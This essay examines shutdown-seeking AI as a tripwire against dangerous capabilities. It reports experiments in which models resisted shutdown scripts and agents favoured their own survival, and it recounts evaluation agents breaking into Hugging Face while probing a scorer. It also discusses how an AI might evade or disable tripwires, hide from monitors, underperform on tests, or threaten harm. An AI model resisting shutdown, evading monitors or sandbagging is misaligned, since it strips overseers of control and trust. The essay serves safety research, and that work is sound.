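# Shutdown as an AI's final goal: an alarm for dangerous capabilities

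## Tripwires, and the idea of an AI that wants to be shut down

A shutdown-seeking AI is an AI whose only or overriding goal is to be shut down. Some AI safety researchers propose building such systems to catch an AI that has become more capable than its developers are comfortable with. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, illustrate the proposal with a robot. Its developers give it the goal of shutting down and lock it in a room whose only door leads to a second room with a clearly marked shutdown button. The robot stays in the first room as long as it cannot get past the lock, and the developers can give it work in the meantime. If it can get past the lock, it walks into the second room and presses the button.

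The developers in this story fear that the robot will escape. Escaping is a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that developers do not want an AI to have or to use freely. Hacking and manipulating people are other examples. The robot uses its new capability to shut itself down, so it is out of action by the time it is dangerous. This is the arrangement's self-disabling function. The arrangement also has an early-warning function. If the developers find a fairly weak robot switched off beside an open door, they learn that their robots can now escape, and they can stop before building a stronger one.

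### Why an AI might resist its off-switch

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and a subgoal is something it wants only as a means. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine whose final goal is to fetch coffee. A sufficiently intelligent machine understands that it will never deliver the coffee if someone switches it off on the way. Disabling the off-switch therefore becomes a subgoal, although nobody asked for that and the machine places no value on its own existence. Russell applies the same reasoning to curing cancer and calculating the digits of pi, and concludes that we can expect AI systems to preserve themselves given "more or less" any definite objective. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, quotes this passage and focuses on the words "more or less", since the reasoning fails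 when the objective is to be switched off, if not in other cases too.

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some subgoals help with so many different final goals that an agent is likely to pursue them whatever it ultimately wants. Self-preservation is the best-known example, and others include acquiring money or computing power. A little experimental evidence supports the claim about self-preservation. Conitzer mentions a study in which curiosity-driven agents in video games learned to avoid dying even when death only sent them back to the start, because the start had become too familiar.

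Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks people have concluded too much from this about whether dangerous AI systems will resist shutdown. He examines a claim that arguments for existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) depend on, which is that it is difficult to design a competent agent that will shut down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to such a catastrophe. He points out that survival can help with one goal without helping with everything an agent wants. An agent might also care about human preferences, and a catastrophe would wreck many other goals. Predicting resistance in these cases requires assumptions about which goals the agent has and how it weighs them, and the standard argument does not supply these. He raises a similar complaint against two mathematical results. One of them, by Krakovna and Kramár,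 assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that fits its training, which leaves its behavior in unfamiliar situations unconstrained. Thorstad replies that an AI that has learned not to steal one kind of snake is unlikely to steal another.

Thorstad does not think the experiments settle the matter either. In the most thorough one he discusses, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen language models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all from 2025) resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When explicitly instructed to comply, GPT-5 resisted 0 per cent of the time and o3 2 per cent, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 per cent of the time. A team at Google DeepMind later found that the resistance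 vanished in three leading models once the instructions explained how to comply or why the shutdown was happening. Thorstad adds that the experiment used only one task, with nothing harmful at stake, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one of the thirteen models.

These doubts matter more to how badly anyone needs a shutdown-seeking AI than to whether one would work, since the robot in the locked room presses its button whether or not other robots would have resisted. If capable systems with ordinary goals mostly obey a clear request to shut down, their developers have less reason to replace those goals with a strange one. But obedience is useful only if somebody notices that something is wrong and makes the request.

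### Ordinary tripwires

A developer can take days to notice that its own AI agents have carried out an attack. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), agents it was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that the agents were probably its own. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

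A tripwire is a mechanism that automatically shuts an AI down, or raises an alarm, when a set condition is met. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed tripwires in *Superintelligence* (2014), along with other methods of limiting what an AI can do. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, developers test the system without its knowledge and shut it down if it crosses some boundary. They may test its behaviour, abilities or internal content. They can also set up a honey pot, which is bait that tempts an AI with bad intentions into an action that reveals them.

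Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, sort tripwires by what they monitor. A semantic tripwire responds to the contents of the AI's thoughts or plans, such as the first signs of a plan to deceive its developers. They liken it to the "assert" statement in programming, which halts a program when something that should be true is false. To build one, a developer must know the AI's algorithms and data structures in detail, and they did not think anyone could yet design the specific contents. A technical tripwire responds to features of the AI's operation that do not depend on what it is thinking, such as whether it has modified its own code. They also count intrusion detection systems as tripwires. These react when code runs somewhere it should not, so the AI cannot quietly build on the progress it made in a failed break-out attempt.

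All of these devices require someone to specify the alarming condition in advance. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that anyone could specify a condition that a sufficiently intelligent agent would be unable to subvert. Conitzer similarly argues that developers may not clearly know which signs of danger to watch for or how to detect them, and that an AI trying to stay hidden makes this harder. By Russell's reasoning, an AI would try to stay hidden, because a tripwire is an off-switch triggered by a sensor. Babcock and colleagues expected that an AI might bypass its tripwires or remove them from itself. They therefore recommended security boundaries inside the enclosure to prevent the AI from disabling the tripwires or learning their details, and they wanted the tripwire code kept out of any memory the AI can read. Developers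 may also ignore or disable a tripwire if they think it keeps going off for no reason.

One suggestion in the same guidelines is very close to the locked room. Babcock and colleagues propose looking at research on honey pots to design fake escape routes with tripwires in them. Such a route could have the same door with the same trap behind it, but it works only if the AI believes it is real, so the developers must keep a secret from a system that may be cleverer than they are. Goldstein and Robinson's robot can know exactly what is in the second room, and the arrangement works better if it does. Conitzer describes the result as a tripwire that the AI wants to succeed, and in his scheme the developers tell the AI about the button.

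The proposal less clearly removes the other difficulty, which is stating the condition. Developers don't have to write a rule that defines "dangerous" for a monitor to apply, but they do have to choose the lock, which determines which abilities will open the door. If the robot becomes dangerous in a way that doesn't help it open the door, it can't reach the button and no alarm sounds. AI companies make similar judgements when they set capability thresholds in their safety policies. In the locked room, developers express the judgement by building something instead of writing it down, which may or may not be easier.

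### Where the idea came from

Most work on shutdown aims for an agent that is indifferent to being shut down. In one common formulation, from Elliott Thornley, a well-designed agent tries neither to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed nor to cause it to be pressed. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky considered agents that want to shut down, but rejected them because such an agent would have a reason to manipulate people into pressing the button. Designers of a shutdown-seeking AI would deliberately give it this desire, which the field had mostly been trying to avoid.

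Martin and colleagues arrived at the idea a year later through mathematical work on AIXI, an idealised and incomputable model of a perfectly general learning agent. They formally defined death for agents of this type and proved that one such agent, which knows its environment and receives only negative rewards, will take an action that is certain to end it if one is available. Their conclusion tentatively suggests using such an agent as a tripwire, because it would have a built-in incentive to destroy itself once it was competent enough, while another agent might go on improving itself toward superintelligence. They conceded that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a serious design problem. They did not say how to tie self-destruction to a particular level of competence.

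The idea surfaced twice more in May 2023, apparently independently, on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety. Zhang (2023), in *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, named it after a character in the animated series *Rick and Morty* whose ultimate goal is to cease to exist and who does what people ask of him in order to achieve it. Zhang added the trip problem, a task set by the developers that lets the AI shut itself down if it finds the solution. The task has to be hard enough that a useful AI normally does its ordinary work instead, and easy enough that the AI solves it long before it could do anything terrible. Zhang advised erring on the easy side and setting several problems at once, each designed to detect a different development. One problem might lie just outside the field in which the AI is supposed to think, and another might be one that only an AI that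 understands its own situation could notice.

The idea of using such an AI as an early warning became clearer in the comments under that post. One critic was confident that nobody could use the promise of shutdown to get difficult work out of a very capable AI, but saw some sense in a fire alarm. Developers who train increasingly strong systems, without knowing which will be the first to exceed human control, could make each one want only to shut down. If one succeeded, they would know that systems above that level were off limits until they had learned how to align them. The critic did not expect this to work either. Zhang replied that the fire alarm was the better idea and needed fewer assumptions.

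Goldstein and Robinson's draft, *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, turned the idea into a general method that combines a shutdown goal with an "unfriendly environment" that keeps the AI from reaching it. They contrasted this with the usual approach of giving an AI goals that match human ones. Human goals are hard to state and achieve, whereas shutdown is easy to state and, if nothing stands in the way, easy to achieve, so an AI that wants it has little need of dangerous subgoals. They also answered the objection about manipulation. In the draft they asked for an environment in which the AI can shut down if, and only if, it has developed a dangerous capability. By the time the paper appeared in 2024, they had dropped the "only if" and were willing to accept false alarms, in which an AI shuts itself down although it is nowhere near a dangerous capability. An AI that can shut down too early is less useful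 than it might have been, they wrote, but could still be quite beneficial.

People commenting on the draft disagreed about whether the idea was new. One commenter, Gwern, wrote that others had proposed it before, as the draft's own citations indicated, and that this version offered no particularly novel or good solutions. The authors replied that *Corrigibility* had considered such agents only briefly before dismissing them, and asked for other work that proposed them. Gwern had not kept track of the idea, considering it not useful. Another participant remembered seeing it many times over roughly a decade, mostly in scattered comment threads, but had no link to offer. An academic objected to this way of criticising a paper, saying that when he referees one he suspects is derivative, he criticises it for that only if he can find the earlier publication.

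Gwern was right that the central idea was already in print. The 2016 paper by Martin and colleagues proposes the tripwire in its conclusion, and it was in the draft's bibliography. Goldstein and Robinson cited it only for the link between negative rewards and shutdown-seeking, and nobody in the exchange seems to have mentioned the proposal. But Martin and colleagues gave the idea only a few sentences, without locked rooms or an equivalent. In this line of papers, an environment constructed to tie shutdown to a chosen capability first appears in 2023.

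Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, credits both earlier papers. He compares the device to a safety valve, which opens when the pressure reaches a certain level, and gives it a more specific design in which the button sits between a weak inner sandbox and a strong outer one. He also asks what assumptions are needed to prove that adding a shutdown goal to an AI does no harm. He writes that the bare argument is imprecise and far from watertight, and his first example of a gap is an AI that shuts itself down by blowing up the world.

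## The argument and the conditions it rests on

The locked room's two functions, self-disabling and early warning, rest on different assumptions, and a developer could get either benefit without the other. Self-disabling deals with an AI that has already become dangerous, while early warning deals with one that nobody has built yet.

### An AI that ends itself, and people who stop

Goldstein and Robinson mostly have self-disabling in mind. They picture an AI already at work outside the laboratory, whose developers worry that it will get onto the internet or learn to hack. Ordinarily someone would have to keep checking for this. With a shutdown goal, the developers could spend less on monitoring, and no human would have to act when the capability appeared. It might appear because the AI goes on learning after its release, or because the world has changed. Conitzer's example of the second is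 a widely publicised discovery that lets an AI shut itself down.

Early warning applies in the laboratory, where developers test one model after another. Conitzer's theorem and the "fire alarm" that a critic proposed under Zhang's post, *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, both rely on it. Conitzer wants the warning to come from a model that is not yet dangerous. In the critic's version, the system that sets off the alarm may already be beyond human control, so developers need it to disable itself as well as warn them.

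The fire alarm needs fewer assumptions about the AI than Zhang's original scheme, because it doesn't rely on the AI to do difficult work in exchange for being allowed to shut down. But it also assumes that people will respond to the alarm.

Goldstein and Robinson also describe a plan that deliberately gives up self-disabling in the deployed AIs. Developers could first build shutdown-seeking AIs to test whether their development process is safe. Once they trusted the process, they would deploy AIs with other final goals instead. This spares users an AI that keeps trying to get itself switched off, but Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that the deployed systems would have no tripwire. A system that became dangerous after release would have no special reason to shut itself down.

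### The premises

Nobody in this literature lists the steps of the argument in quite the following form, but each author supplies some of them. Self-disabling rests on five premises:

1. The AI still has the shutdown goal when the dangerous capability appears.
2. The capability opens an exit (a route to shutdown) before it is great enough to do harm.
3. The AI recognises the exit.
4. Taking the exit at once, and doing nothing else, is the AI's best option, given what it wants.
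5. The shutdown ends the danger.

If all five hold, an AI that becomes dangerous removes itself before it has hurt anyone. Early warning applies the first four to a weaker model and needs two more:

6. Developers try a model of intermediate strength, which can reach the exit but cannot yet do serious harm, before they build a dangerous one.
7. People stop when that model shuts itself down.

The premise about exits is that getting out must take less skill than doing harm. For instance, Conitzer suggests that developers who fear manipulation could set puzzles about what other people think and want, and have the inner sandbox open when the AI solves them. These puzzles must be easier than manipulating the people the AI talks to.

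The premise about the AI's best option is more demanding than it looks, because an AI that wants only to shut down may still have reasons to do other things first. Conitzer imagines one such AI that rearranges the world so that its shutdown plan cannot fail, and another that releases several powerful AIs to make sure it is really gone.

Martin and colleagues come close to proving this premise for their idealised agent, but they assume most of the others. Their proof does not cover whether the agent's death would end the danger.

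### What survives when a premise fails

Failures of the first two premises are the most serious, because they can defeat both functions. If training never gave the AI a shutdown goal (premise 1), neither a weak model nor a strong one will shut itself down, and the developers will see nothing unusual. The failure is less serious if only the strong model lacks the goal. Goldstein and Robinson concede that their proposal does not really help with an AI that behaves well in tests so that people will release it, or with one whose desires change later. A more capable AI might do either when a simpler one would not. Self-disabling then fails, but early warning can still work, because the simpler model will already have shut itself down and the developers will have stopped. Zhang defended the scheme on similar grounds, arguing that if capabilities rise in small steps, the AI will be able to shut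 itself down, and will do so, before its goal has had much chance to generalise in some unexpected direction.

If a dangerous capability gives an AI no way to shut itself down (premise 2), the AI keeps running, and a weaker model with a little of the same capability can't raise the alarm. The developers may still get a warning if another capability that does allow shutdown happens to develop first. The failure is less complete if the AI becomes able to shut itself down only after it has become dangerous. Its shutdown might then end a threat that nobody else could have stopped, though perhaps not before it had done damage.

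If an AI does not notice that it can shut down (premise 3), this is more likely to undermine early warning than self-disabling. Goldstein and Robinson remark that a less capable AI may be unable to work out which capabilities it would need to shut down, while a highly capable one may simply do so. A weak model could therefore have the skill to shut down without realising it. The developers would then continue to a stronger model, which might immediately see how to shut down and do it. Conitzer tries to prevent this by telling the AI about the button.

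If an AI has better options than shutting down immediately (premise 4), self-disabling fails, because the AI may do harm during the delay. Early warning can still work with some delay. If a weak model spends an hour on something pointless before it presses the button, its developers still learn what they needed to know, though they learn nothing if it waits until they have finished testing it. The reasons for waiting may also apply only to strong models, which have more ways to prepare the world for their departure.

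Suppose next that the AI shuts down as planned but the danger continues (premise 5), perhaps because the AI left copies or successors behind. Self-disabling has then failed. Early warning still mostly works, since the model that triggers the warning should be too weak to leave anything dangerous behind. The critic's fire alarm doesn't have this protection if the first system to shut down is already superintelligent.

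The last two premises matter only for early warning. If developers jump straight to a dangerous model (premise 6), they get no warning, but the model can still shut itself down. A dangerous model can also still shut itself down if people ignored a weaker model's shutdown (premise 7), provided that they left the exits unchanged. Conitzer worries that developers might instead respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox, because they want the AI to get on with its job. They would then be ignoring the warning and removing the exit that their next model would have used to disable itself.

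### Conitzer's theorem

Conitzer asks what one would have to assume to prove that the device works. He describes an AI by its capabilities vector, a list with one score for each capability. He calls one vector lower than another if it has a lower score for every capability. A vector is dangerous if an AI with those scores could break out of the outer sandbox, manipulate people, release further AIs into the world or do anything similar.

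His Assumption 1 is that for every dangerous vector *c* there is a lower vector *a* with the following properties:

- (a) An AI with the scores in *a*, or with any higher ones, can break out of the inner sandbox.
- (b) At some point developers try an AI with a vector *b* that lies between *a* and *c*, and they finish evaluating it before they try anything more powerful.
- (c) Given its objective, this AI does break out immediately and press the button.
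- (d) People then immediately stop creating stronger AI.

Informal Theorem 1 is that, under Assumption 1, nobody will ever create an AI with a dangerous capabilities vector. To prove this by contradiction, suppose that somebody creates an AI with a dangerous vector *c*. By (b), developers had already tried and evaluated an AI with a lower vector *b*. Since *b* is above *a*, that AI could get out of the inner sandbox, by (a), and by (c) it did so and pressed the button. By (d), people then stopped creating stronger AI. But the AI with vector *c* is stronger, so nobody created it, which contradicts the supposition.

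As an invented example, score each AI on hacking and persuasion, in that order, and suppose that an AI becomes dangerous at (8, 3). The developers build an inner sandbox that any AI scoring at least (5, 2) can leave. They then try a model that scores (6, 2.5). It exceeds both thresholds, so it gets out and presses the button. The developers stop, so they never build the model at (8, 3).

The same example shows how demanding the assumption is. The intermediate model has to score between 5 and 8 on hacking and between 2 and 3 on persuasion. A model at (6, 4) could reach the exit but would not satisfy the assumption, because the dangerous model at (8, 3) is a worse persuader and so is not stronger in every respect. If developers had promised only to build nothing stronger in every respect, they could build the dangerous model without breaking their promise. With twenty capabilities, the intermediate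 model would have to fall within twenty such ranges at once. Developers can make the assumption easier to satisfy by providing exits that require only one skill. If an exit required a hacking score of 5 and no persuasion, the intermediate model's persuasion score could be anywhere between 0 and 3.

An exit at (5, 2) is also not guaranteed to let out a brilliant hacker with no social skills. Such an AI, at (9, 1), may be dangerous, but it is not above (5, 2). Assumption 1 covers *every* dangerous vector, so this AI needs its own lower exit and its own intermediate model. Conitzer concludes that developers must anticipate all the dangerous capabilities when they set up the inner sandbox.

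Condition (b) excludes large sudden jumps in capability, so that developers get "fair warning". Condition (c) requires the intermediate model to have the right goal, know about the exit and prefer to use it immediately. Condition (d) fails if people push ahead after a shutdown. Conitzer calls these assumptions rather strong. He offers the exercise to show how hard it is to make the arrangement foolproof, and does not claim that it should convince anyone that all will be well.

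Assumption 1 does not include the premise that shutdown ends the danger, and the theorem holds without it. The model that presses the button is harmless. If it were dangerous, then by the assumption a weaker model would already have shut itself down, and the developers would have stopped. So in the proof no dangerous AI ever shuts itself down, because none is ever built. The safety comes entirely from people stopping. The shutdown at (6, 2.5) matters only as a signal, and developers would be equally safe without a shutdown goal if they had an ordinary test that reliably showed when a model had passed (5, 2), and stopped there. The shutdown goal gives a model a reason to show what it can do, whereas a model that wanted to keep running might do badly on the ordinary test on purpose.

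This means the theorem does not closely match the benefit that Goldstein and Robinson emphasise, which is that a shutdown goal "allows us to fail in a safe way so that we may try again". In their account, if an AI shuts down too soon or misbehaves to get itself shut down, its developers adjust its environment and start a new version. Under Conitzer's condition (d), the developers may not make that new version stronger.

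Self-disabling matters most in cases the theorem doesn't cover. Suppose the developers go directly from (4, 1.5) to (8, 3). This breaks condition (b), so the theorem no longer applies. But the new model is above (5, 2), so it can leave the inner sandbox as soon as they switch it on. If the first five premises are true of it, it will leave, and the developers will find a dangerous model that has already shut itself down. They have lost their early warning and are relying on the good behaviour of a system that could have done great damage.

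### Whether adding the goal could do harm

Developers who doubt that they can meet all these conditions may still wonder whether trying the shutdown goal could do any harm. Conitzer points out that they can use other safety techniques to make the AI's secondary goal (what it pursues when it cannot shut itself down) as safe as possible, and add the shutdown goal as a failsafe. He asks whether anyone could prove that adding it never makes the AI less safe and can make it safer, though it would waste some computing.

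Such a result would be valuable because developers would not need a complete list of dangers. If they forget about persuasion and build an exit only for hacking, their models may still become good hackers before they become good persuaders. One of the models would then shut down, and the developers would turn to a safer path. This depends on luck, but the developers could not get this warning without the shutdown goal.

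Conitzer does not think anyone can prove in general that a shutdown goal is harmless. Developers might accidentally release an AI more powerful than they intended, and it might turn out to be good for humanity. If a shutdown goal had removed that AI, the goal would have made things worse. To exclude this case, he suggests assuming that people want every AI with an uncomfortable level of capability to shut down, even if some of these AIs would have been wonderful. This assumption seems modest, because developers who add a shutdown goal out of fear of a capability have more or less made that decision already.

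The goal could still cause harm, however. Conitzer himself describes an AI that works well for years without finding a way to shut itself down, until people depend on it, perhaps for their survival. Then one day it succeeds. If a new discovery showed the AI how to do so, going back to an earlier model may not help, because that model could now use the discovery too. He also warns that false confidence in the failsafe may lead people to advance more quickly or neglect other safety work, leaving them worse off even if the failsafe itself does no harm.

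The goal may also encourage an AI to acquire the capability that its developers fear. Zhang lists this as a possible drawback of trip problems. Goldstein and Robinson reply that dangerous capabilities are useful for most goals, so they doubt that other AIs would be measurably less motivated to develop them. They add that the capabilities are in some sense not dangerous in a shutdown-seeking AI, which will use them only to shut down. This second reply assumes that the rest of the argument works. If the AI learns to hack to reach its button and then finds a reason to wait, it will still be running and able to hack.

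In their earlier draft, Goldstein and Robinson suggested a goal that would avoid this incentive. The AI would want to shut down *if* it developed the dangerous capability, which they treated as wanting either to lack the capability or to shut down. An AI that had never learned to hack would already have achieved this goal and would have no reason to learn. They noted that a reward function with this structure would be difficult to design, and the idea does not appear in the published paper. An AI that had already achieved its goal also wouldn't work in exchange for being shut down, so its developers would have to give it some other reason to be useful.

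A reader of the same draft described a more troubling possibility, in which an AI does harm so that people will switch it off. The reader compared two AIs that threaten to blow up a building, one to get money for a staples factory and the other to get itself shut down. The first has something to lose by making threats, because people would try to switch it off and it would then make no staples. Switching off the second would give it what it asked for. The reader saw no convincing reason for the second AI to stop at threats, since doing real damage might make people act sooner. Another participant answered that people should commit to shutting the AI down whenever it makes a plausible threat. That would remove most of the motive for violence, but the AI could then get out of its work by threatening someone.

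A shutdown-seeking AI would have no need to threaten anyone if it had an easier way to shut down. The danger arises when it can do serious harm and its developers have given it no quick way to use that ability to shut down, most likely because they overlooked or underestimated the ability. This is a problem for Conitzer's weaker question, whose appeal was that it seemed not to require a complete list of dangers. An ordinary AI with the same overlooked ability might also be dangerous, since it could have reasons to hide and keep itself running, whereas a shutdown-seeking AI might have a reason to do something terrible openly. Proving that adding the goal never hurts would require showing that the second risk is never greater than the first, even for capabilities nobody had thought of.

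## Why the AI would shut down at once, and when it would wait

The argument's fourth premise is that an AI able to shut itself down does so at once, without doing anything else first. Zhang expects that an AI that becomes able to shut itself down "immediately does so". Martin and colleagues proved something close to this for an idealised agent whose shutdown method is certain to work. An AI with any doubt that its method will work may do better to prepare before it tries, and the preparation could be dangerous.

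### What death is worth to an ideal agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent and its environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns a percept, made up of an observation and a numerical reward. Martin and colleagues treat the agent as a rule that turns the history so far into the next action. If no percept arrives, the rule has no new input and the agent never acts again. They define the agent's death as the end of its percepts.

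The probabilities of all the percepts that could come next normally add up to 1. Martin and colleagues let them add up to less and interpret the shortfall as the agent's chance of dying at that step. If an action can lead to only two percepts, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, the agent has a 0.2 chance of dying. Such shortfalls already arise in AIXI, which makes predictions by weighing up every environment that a program of a certain kind can describe. Some of those programs get stuck and produce nothing more, and no algorithm can filter them all out.

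The value of an action is roughly the average reward per step that the agent can expect after taking it, with later steps usually counting for less. The calculation weights each possible reward by the probability of the percept that contains it. If an action is certain to kill the agent, all these probabilities are 0, so its value is exactly 0. Martin and colleagues also prove that the agent behaves as if it had entered a permanent state that gives a reward of 0 at every step. The agent doesn't need a concept of death for this, and its designers don't need to specify the 0.

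Two theorems follow for an agent that knows exactly how its environment works. Both assume that at least one available action has a nonzero value.

- **Theorem 7.** If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids certain death. Some action has a value other than 0, and with no negative rewards that value must be above 0. Certain death is worth 0, so the agent has something better to do.
- **Theorem 8.** If rewards are always negative, the agent takes an action that is certain to kill it whenever it has one. Every other action leaves some chance of survival and so has a value below 0. Certain death, at 0, is the best option available.

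If an agent can earn a reward of 0.9 at every step and dying is worth 0, it avoids death. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes each step of living worth -0.1, while dying is still worth 0, so the agent seeks death. It does so immediately, because waiting one step before dying would add a reward of -0.1.

This result is surprising because subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does. If one job gives a reward of 0.9 per step and another gives 0.4, subtracting 1 from each leaves -0.1 and -0.6, and the agent still prefers the first. Death is the only option whose value doesn't change. An agent with shifted rewards should therefore rank its jobs as before, as long as it has no way to die.

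The theorems cover only certain death, but a shift in rewards can also change an agent's attitude to risk. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe an environment in which a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a risky one gives 2 but carries a 50% chance of death. If each step counts half as much as the one before, always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3. Subtracting 3 from both rewards changes these values to -2 and -1/3, so the agent now prefers the risky action.

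No one could build the agent in Theorems 7 and 8, which knows its environment from the start. Martin and colleagues warn that the agents they study are incomputable and that real ones may behave differently. Theorem 8 also requires every reward to be negative. If developers gave the agent a positive reward for good work, living could be worth more than 0 again, and the agent would have a reason to keep running.

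Wyeth and Hutter question a more basic assumption, that the lost probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. (Hutter is an author of both papers.) They know of no strong arguments for it. A program that stops making predictions may describe a world in which the agent dies, but it may also just be an incomplete hypothesis, in which case the missing probability represents ignorance about what comes next. They consider an agent that responds to this ignorance by assuming the worst. If the lowest possible reward is 0, this agent values actions exactly as one that expects death would, so the two interpretations are hard to tell apart.

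When rewards run from -1 to 0, as they would for a shutdown-seeking agent, its behavior depends on whether it treats a gap in its predictions as death or as ignorance to be met with pessimism. A pessimistic agent assumes the worst continuation, which is then -1 at every step forever. If it were receiving -0.1 a step, it would therefore avoid the action that Theorem 8 has it take. Wyeth and Hutter's definitions thus imply that negative rewards make an agent seek death only if it treats a gap in its predictions as its own death. They do not draw this conclusion themselves, and they do not think that ignorance alone justifies pessimism.

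### What a survivor learns

Agents that have to learn about their environment face a further problem because they cannot learn from their own deaths. Suppose an agent starts out thinking two hypotheses equally likely. The first is that every step carries a 10 per cent risk of death, and the second is that there is no risk, with everything else the same. Dying would be evidence for the first hypothesis, but the agent can never observe it, so the odds of that hypothesis can only fall. Each step the agent survives multiplies them by 0.9, which brings them to about one to ten after 22 steps and about one to a hundred after 44.

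Martin and colleagues prove this in general. A learning agent's belief in the true, risky environment never rises relative to its belief in a safe version of the same environment, and it falls whenever the agent survives a risk (Theorem 10). AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it is following shrinks towards 0, however risky that path actually is (Theorem 11). AIXI may still believe that it would die if it did something else. For example, if it has always walked along a cliff and never jumped, it has learned nothing about jumping. Martin and colleagues remark that AIXI becomes sure that it is immortal only by taking risks and surviving.

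A shutdown-seeking AI would take such risks on purpose. Martin and colleagues do not discuss what happens if its attempts fail, but their result suggests that it could stop trying. Suppose an AI is 90 per cent confident that a button is real, and thinks that a real button works half the time. Its confidence would fall to about 22 per cent after five failed presses, and below 1 per cent after ten. If each press takes a little time, the AI will eventually give up. If the developers then repaired the button, or the AI gained the skill it had lacked, it might not try again.

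An AI that has failed to shut itself down may give up, and whether it tries again depends on what it thinks went wrong. A robot that fails to pick a lock learns about the lock and its own skill, but nothing about the shutdown button in the next room. If it later gets better at picking locks and knows it, it has a reason to try again. The danger is greater when a route to shutdown looks the same to the AI before and after it becomes usable, because the earlier failures still seem to apply. Developers could reduce the danger by telling the AI when something relevant has changed, though they will often find out late. If the AI has given up, the fact that it keeps running is not evidence that it is harmless.

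### Agents that end their episodes

Much simpler agents that people do build also head for an exit when every step carries a penalty. AI textbooks illustrate this with an agent in a small grid that has a good exit and a bad one. If the penalty is large enough, the agent heads for the nearest exit, even a bad one. For example, a corridor might have a bad exit one step away, worth -1, and a good exit four steps away, worth 1. With a penalty of 0.5 per step, the bad exit gives a total of -1.5 and the good exit gives -1, so the agent takes the good exit. With a penalty of 1 per step, the bad exit gives -2 and the good exit gives -3, so the agent takes the bad exit.

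Kostrikov and colleagues described a similar effect in 2018 in imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert's demonstrations. When rewards are always negative, the agent can get a higher total by ending the episode early than by continuing to copy the expert. With a reward of -0.1 per step, for instance, a hundred-step episode totals -10 and a five-step episode only -0.5. Designers of these systems want the agent to carry on, so they see this as a fault to correct.

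The curiosity-driven game players that Conitzer cites from work by Burda and colleagues avoided dying, because death only returned them to the start of the game, which they already knew well, and they kept receiving percepts. Whether an agent seeks or avoids an ending depends on how the ending compares with continuing. In an ordinary learning system, the designers control both sides of that comparison, sometimes without noticing.

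These cases support the claim that an off-the-shelf learning method can produce an agent that tries to end its episode as soon as possible. They are weaker evidence about an advanced AI, because simple agents can practise ending an episode thousands of times, with training starting a new one each time. Goldstein and Robinson would give their AI similar practice by putting a shutdown button in its training environment and giving it a large reward each time it presses the button.

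When Goldstein and Robinson posted their draft, Gwern objected that this would not work for a generalist model trained on many tasks. The model would learn to use the button only in the one environment where doing so had been rewarded, and would detect almost at once that it was now in a different one. Goldstein answered that developers can give some AI systems built on language models a goal in plain English, and that "your goal is to be shut down" is easier to define than most goals. He acknowledged that the details could be difficult. His suggestion would be fairly cheap to test with current models.

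Nobody appears to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 that gives a language-model agent the goal of being shut down, provides an exit, and records whether the agent takes it and how long it waits. The closest experiments measure whether agents accept shutdown while pursuing another goal. *ShutdownMod* (2026), for example, inserts a shutdown request into a recorded run of an agent's work, gives the agent a way to verify who sent the request, and records whether the agent halts. Agents that carried on gave reasons, such as the importance of the task and doubts about the sender's authority, that should not matter to an agent whose goal is to be shut down.

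In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), language-model agents shared a lake with limited resources and could vote to exile members, including themselves. They accepted their own removal 4 per cent of the time when resources were plentiful, 8 per cent under pressure and 34 per cent when the scarcity was fatal. Seven of the eight models favoured their own survival over a peer's. The agents voted differently when a note told them what to want, which is a mildly encouraging sign that a prompt could install a shutdown goal. But leaving a simulated lake is not the same as being switched off, and the agents mostly refused removal even when the scarcity was fatal.

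*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a method for altering a very small model's internal activity so that it chooses "stop" over "keep" in invented shutdown scenarios, without changing its answers to other questions. The paper cautions that a preference for "keep" does not show that the model has any motive to preserve itself. Similarly, a model that chooses "stop" may have no goal that would lead it to look for a way to shut down that nobody had pointed out.

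Other experiments give agents an exit, but as a way to do the job better. The prompts in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tell agents that they may quit a task at any time, or that they must quit when they cannot rule out harm. In *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (2025), agents in simulated physical environments can end an episode when they finish, or a second copy of the model can end it if they are stuck. An experimenter could adapt either setup by making the exit the goal and putting an obstacle in front of it.

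*A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* (2026), from the blog Slime Mold Time Mold, suggests checking whether an AI has the goal by giving it a chance to shut itself down and seeing if it does. This would catch an AI that had plainly failed to acquire the goal. It would reveal little about whether the AI would delay, because it has nothing to prepare for when a way to shut down is obvious and available. A harder test would offer a way to shut down that the AI expects to work most of the time, but not always.

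### Why an AI might prepare first

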